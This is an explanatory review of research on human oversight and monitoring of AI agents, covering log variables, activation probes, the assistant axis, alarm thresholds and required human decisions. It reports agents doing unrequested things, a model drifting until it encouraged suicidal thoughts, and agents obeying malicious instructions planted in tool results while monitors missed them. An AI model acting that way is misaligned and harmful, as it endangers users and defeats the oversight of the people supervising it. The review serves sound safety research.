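Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. The developers oversaw agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the task with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never looked at its written reasoning of their own accord. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the developers split their work into small tasks that an agent could finish quickly.

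Developers who did notice trouble during a run usually relied on an indirect sign, such as an unusually long run time. One said that after half an hour or an hour the agent would start doing "random things" that nobody had asked for. Another found that correcting an agent that had gone wrong didn't get it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Late discovery then wastes work. If the agent goes wrong after ten minutes and the developer notices after 40, half an hour is lost.

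The developers put most of their effort into reviewing the finished work, but took shortcuts there too. Many treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company, and the tasks were small, so the study is weak evidence about agents that run for hours.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's ironies to agents. An agent produces more text than its supervisor can read, and it asks for permission so often that people stop paying attention to the requests. An agent that asks every two minutes would make 240 requests in an eight-hour day, and reading each one carefully for 30 seconds would take two hours. Supervisors also lose the skills they need to catch mistakes, because they no longer do the work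 themselves.

This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on fading skills comes from older automation and from chatbots. Its evidence on coding agents comes partly from interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Passi co-wrote both papers, so their findings aren't independent. The argument is plausible, but no one has yet followed people who supervise agents over time and shown that their oversight gets worse.

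### Would a better record help?

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested a method for organising the record of an agent's work. It groups related actions, links each group to the request behind it and to its result, and keeps pointers to the original evidence. They tried it on three sets of 100 software cases containing decisions or program behaviour that a user ought to check. In one set, every program had five planted changes that altered its documented behaviour but passed all the existing tests. For example, a scoring program might accept answers similar to the correct one when it should require an exact match.

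Eight language models looked for the problems with and without the organised record. With the record, their average score for locating the altered code rose from 0.41 to 0.56 out of 1 on the planted changes. In a set drawn from real conversations with coding agents, the share of cases in which they cited at least one correct piece of evidence rose from about 50% to 56%.

Longer records made the task harder. For three of the models, the share in the real conversations fell from 67% in the shortest third of the records to 42% in the longest. The organised record added about 11 percentage points in the longest third, less than half of that loss.

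Sun and colleagues also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. Codex then told the user about problems it had left out without the method. For instance, the training data in one task included examples derived from the validation data, which should be kept separate for checking the model. But language models did the checking in all of these experiments, so it is unknown whether a human supervisor would notice a problem sooner.

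### Are agents surprising in the same way?

An agent's run usually meets all three of Woods and Sarter's conditions for automation surprise. A single instruction can set off hundreds of actions, so the agent takes nearly all of them without an immediately preceding command. The supervisor's understanding also has gaps, and these are harder to close than a pilot's. A pilot can learn the rules by which an autopilot changes mode, because an engineer can write them down. But no manual would have predicted the behavior that one of the developers described, in which an agent made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and decided differently in another part of the same project.

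Feedback from an agent is weak for a different reason. A mode label gives a pilot too little information, whereas an agent may write thousands of words about what it is doing. Those words may be misleading, since a language model's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer. In both cases the data are present, but the system's observability is low.

The real conversations in Sun and colleagues' test came from an existing dataset, and in each one the user objected to something the agent had done. Reviewers checked that the evidence was already in the record before the user objected, much as the wrong cruising altitude was in the flight computer before the missed descent. But the researchers selected the sessions because they fit this pattern, so the sessions can't be used to estimate how often it occurs. There is no estimate yet for AI agents like the Dutch survey's figure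 of three surprises a year.

### Variables outside the model

A supervisor who wants to watch trends needs something to measure. Some candidates need only a log of what the agent does. Suppose an agent has to correct a date format in a company's billing software:

| Variable | A worrying trend | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Files and systems touched | Six of the last ten actions were outside the billing folder, up from none | The fault comes from a shared file |
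| Permissions used | The agent starts using passwords it hasn't needed before | The task has reached a stage that requires them |
| Spending | The cost of each completed step keeps doubling | The later steps are harder |
| Attempts for each passing test | 1, then 2, then 5, then 9 | Some tests are badly written |
| Distance from the assigned task | The agent is redesigning the invoice page | The user asked for that in a later message |

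Spending is the easiest variable to project, because it has a clear unit and usually a limit. An agent that has spent $20 of a $50 budget and is spending $1.50 a minute will run out in 20 minutes. The number of attempts the agent needs to pass its tests is the closest equivalent of control effort. That number can keep rising while the outcome looks steady, because the tests pass in the end every time.

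Supervisors probably most want to know how far an agent has strayed from its task, but that distance has no natural unit. Another language model could rate it from 0 to 10 after each step, but its ratings would contain errors. Simpler patterns are easier to count. *Wink* (2026), an analysis of coding agents in everyday use, measures patterns such as switching back and forth between tools and stopping too early.

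None of these variables would reveal a planted change like the one in the scoring program. The change might alter one line in the right file, at almost no cost, and pass every test on the first attempt. Somebody has to compare the result with what the user wanted, as with an aircraft following a wrongly entered route.

### Directions inside the model

Other candidates come from the model's internal calculations. As a language model writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of these numbers that rises or falls with some property of the model's behaviour.

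Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its usual helpful character. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their work built on the "persona vectors" of Chen and colleagues, who had found directions that govern character traits and shown that training can push a model along them, often unexpectedly.

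They asked each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a pirate. For every role, the model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, which makes 1,200 answers. The researchers discarded roles the model didn't play convincingly and averaged the activations for the rest. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers and then subtracted:

assistant axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations in the other roles

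To find the model's position on this axis at a given turn of a conversation, they averaged the activations over its reply and projected the average onto the axis. The arithmetic is easy to follow with two numbers in place of thousands. Suppose the assistant's average is (5, 6) and the average of the roles is (2, 2). The axis is then (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and dividing by the length gives weights of 0.6 and 0.8:

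| Reply | Average activations | Position: 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second |
|---|---|---|
| Usual assistant | (5, 6) | 7.8 |
| Turn 1 | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| Turn 2 | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Turn 3 | (3, 4) | 5.0 |
| Turn 4 | (9, 3) | 7.8 |

In the first three turns, the positions move away from the assistant and towards the other roles, whose average is at 2.8. At turn 4 the model appears to be back to normal, but its activations are as far from the usual assistant's as the average role's are. The projection can't detect this difference because the activations have moved at right angles to the axis.

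Lu and colleagues plotted such paths for simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, in which another language model played the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual position when helping with code or writing, but drifted a long way in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models, regardless of which of three other models played the user. In one conversation with a user in simulated distress, Llama drifted steadily and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

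### Does the position predict what the model does next?

To test whether a model's position predicts harmful replies, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening turns in which a model played some role. They measured its position and then followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, one at a time. The correlation between position and the share of harmful replies was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies. Further away, the share depended a lot on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

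This test used the position after one turn, not the trend over several. Another of their results suggests that trends may be less useful here than in a tank. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but for only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous turn. The model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, whereas a tank's level depends largely on its level a minute earlier. A straight line through the earlier turns could therefore be wrong as soon as the user changes the subject. The path may still be informative when each message builds on the last, as in the conversation with the distressed user.

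Timing matters as well as accuracy. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied a failure with a clear starting point, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches its length limit. They trained probes, which are simple formulas that turn the activations at each token into a score between 0 and 1. They then chose a score threshold so that at most 5% of normal responses in a separate sample would trigger the alarm.

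In two small models, Apertus 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the typical first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began. At 50 tokens a second, that is three to five seconds, enough for a program to stop the model but hardly enough for a person to work out what is wrong. In a third model, Mistral 7B, the typical first alarm came after the repetition had started.

These differences were mostly not visible in AUROC, the usual measure of a probe's quality. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed response scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Each response is represented by its highest score, so a late alarm counts as much as an early one. In Apertus, AUROC was above 0.96 whichever layer the probe read, but the probe flagged a seven times larger share of the tokens just before the repetition at the best layer than at the worst.

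A model's confidence is a simpler variable. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.7 and one with a probability of 1% has 4.6. *TRACER* (2026) combines surprisal over a whole conversation between an agent and a user into a risk score, on the assumption that uncertainty leads to breakdowns. For repetition, De Negri and colleagues had to treat low surprisal as the warning sign, because models repeat themselves with high confidence. Even then, confidence gave early warning only slightly more often than random alarms did. Low surprisal can therefore be a good or a bad sign depending on the failure, whereas low airspeed on an approach is always bad.

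### From a score to an alarm

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be a poor alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors on an agent that read tool results containing planted malicious instructions. The monitors had to predict from the agent's activations whether it would obey the instructions. When its threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms, the monitor with the best AUROC, 0.92, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. The study's main activation monitor caught two.

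This can happen because AUROC covers all thresholds, while an operator has to choose one above the scores of nearly all safe cases. If a few safe cases score very high, the threshold has to be higher still, and most of the dangerous cases fall below it. The same monitors did better elsewhere. Combined with ordinary text analysis, they caught 64% of high-stakes requests and 72% of coming refusals at the 5% setting. Gao therefore doesn't conclude that such monitors always fail. The agent test was also small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance.

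Agents make false alarms worse because they offer so many chances for one. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in ten checks is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Setting a threshold with confidence also takes a lot of data. Gao calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent safe cases to be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. A test on browser tasks had only 23, so Gao's procedure did not set a threshold.

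### How far the comparison with aircraft holds

Engineers know why an aircraft stalls when it flies too slowly, and they measure the stall speed in test flights. Nobody has derived a comparable limit for the assistant axis. Lu and colleagues set their limit at the 25th percentile of the positions in their own sample because it gave the best balance between safety and ability.

Position on the axis also affects how the models behave. Lu and colleagues automatically corrected the activations in Qwen and Llama whenever the position fell below that limit. This cut harmful replies to a set of manipulative prompts by nearly 60% without reducing the models' scores on four tests of ability. But such a correction would also hide trouble, as other automation can, because the corrected position would never fall below the limit, however far the conversation would otherwise have pushed it. A supervisor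 would learn more from the size of the correction, just as a pilot learns more from aileron use than from bank angle when ice is building up on one wing.

A larger problem is that the measure may not cover what matters. The main directions along which the roles differed accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activations during ordinary conversations. The activations also moved least along the axis during coding, so a coding agent could delete the wrong files while still sounding like a helpful assistant. Choosing the right variable matters as much here as in plants and aircraft, but designers have less theory to guide them.

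Retraining may also change what a direction means, although Lu and colleagues found nearly identical main directions in Gemma before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The safe limit can also move while the direction stays the same. In Gao's agent test, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% for the main monitors on new tasks, even though the model hadn't changed. An operator would have to check the limits after every update and whenever the agent got a new kind of work.

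Some failures also have no preceding trend to detect. An agent can delete a database with a single command, and every variable may be normal one step earlier. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) examined failed conversations and agent runs and found that only a small fraction of turns were highly relevant to the failure, and that these tended to come late. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models could tell from the early steps of a run if it would end in an unethical act, and the models did poorly at the early stages. Those steps were deliberately designed to look harmless, so the result applies to hard cases and not to typical ones. Still, both studies suggest that agents often give less warning than a slowly filling tank.

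### Should oversight depend on monitoring?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a person looks for evidence of a problem among many harmless signals. It lists three preconditions: the information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. The assistant axis is often unavailable, because customers who use a commercial model over the internet usually can't see its activations. A long log of the agent's actions may be available, but the overseer may not detect the relevant information in it.

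Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell good from bad and how readily they act. The standard measure of the first is

d′ = z(share of harmful decisions stopped) − z(share of harmless decisions stopped)

where z converts a share into standard deviations. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, ten of them harmful. The first two overseers below are equally good at telling them apart, and the third has a better display:

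| Overseer | d′ | Harmful decisions stopped | Harmless decisions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in readily | 2 | 8 of 10 | 158 of 990 |
| Steps in reluctantly | 2 | 5 of 10 | 23 of 990 |
| Steps in reluctantly, with a better display | 3 | 8 of 10 | 23 of 990 |

An overseer who has stopped the agent 158 times unnecessarily will probably become more reluctant to intervene, and will then miss more of the harmful decisions. Telling overseers to be more careful mostly moves them back up the table, toward more interruptions. A better display could help them catch more harmful decisions without the extra interruptions.

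These figures assume that the overseer looks at every decision. An overseer who looks at only a third will stop at most about three in ten harmful decisions, even with the better display. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) start from this weakness in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*. They call human monitoring at runtime "by itself, structurally insufficient", because people pay less attention the more reliable the system is. In their view, neither training nor a better interface nor a more reliable agent can fix this.

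They propose building certain human decisions into the process, at points they call non-delegable junctures. Their example is a research method in which an agent sorts texts into categories. People must choose the relevant concepts, decide which categories to keep, and then discuss the categories with others who know the subject. The software blocks the agent from applying the categories until these steps are complete, so the safeguard doesn't depend on anybody noticing a problem in time.

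Lehle and Kaesmayr present this as an addition to monitoring, so they disagree with Gaube and colleagues less than it first seems. Gaube and colleagues also accept that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive watching, and that real-time oversight may be impossible when many agents work together. They want other people to look for problems in the records accumulated over days or weeks, where a slow trend may be easier to see.

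The claim that no interface can repair monitoring is stronger than the evidence for it. Lehle and Kaesmayr infer it from earlier research on complacency and vigilance, and haven't tested their own proposal. The Trendicon experiments showed that a display can greatly improve what people notice, but those participants were watching the screen, and Lehle and Kaesmayr doubt that supervisors will keep doing so.

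A required decision can also become a formality, as the permission requests that Mitchell and colleagues describe already have for some users. People are more likely to give proper attention to three substantial decisions in a project than to 240 requests a day. Required decisions make most sense just before an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, where a trend may give no warning. But an agent that strays a little further from its task at every step may not reach such a point for hours, and until then only monitoring can reveal the drift.
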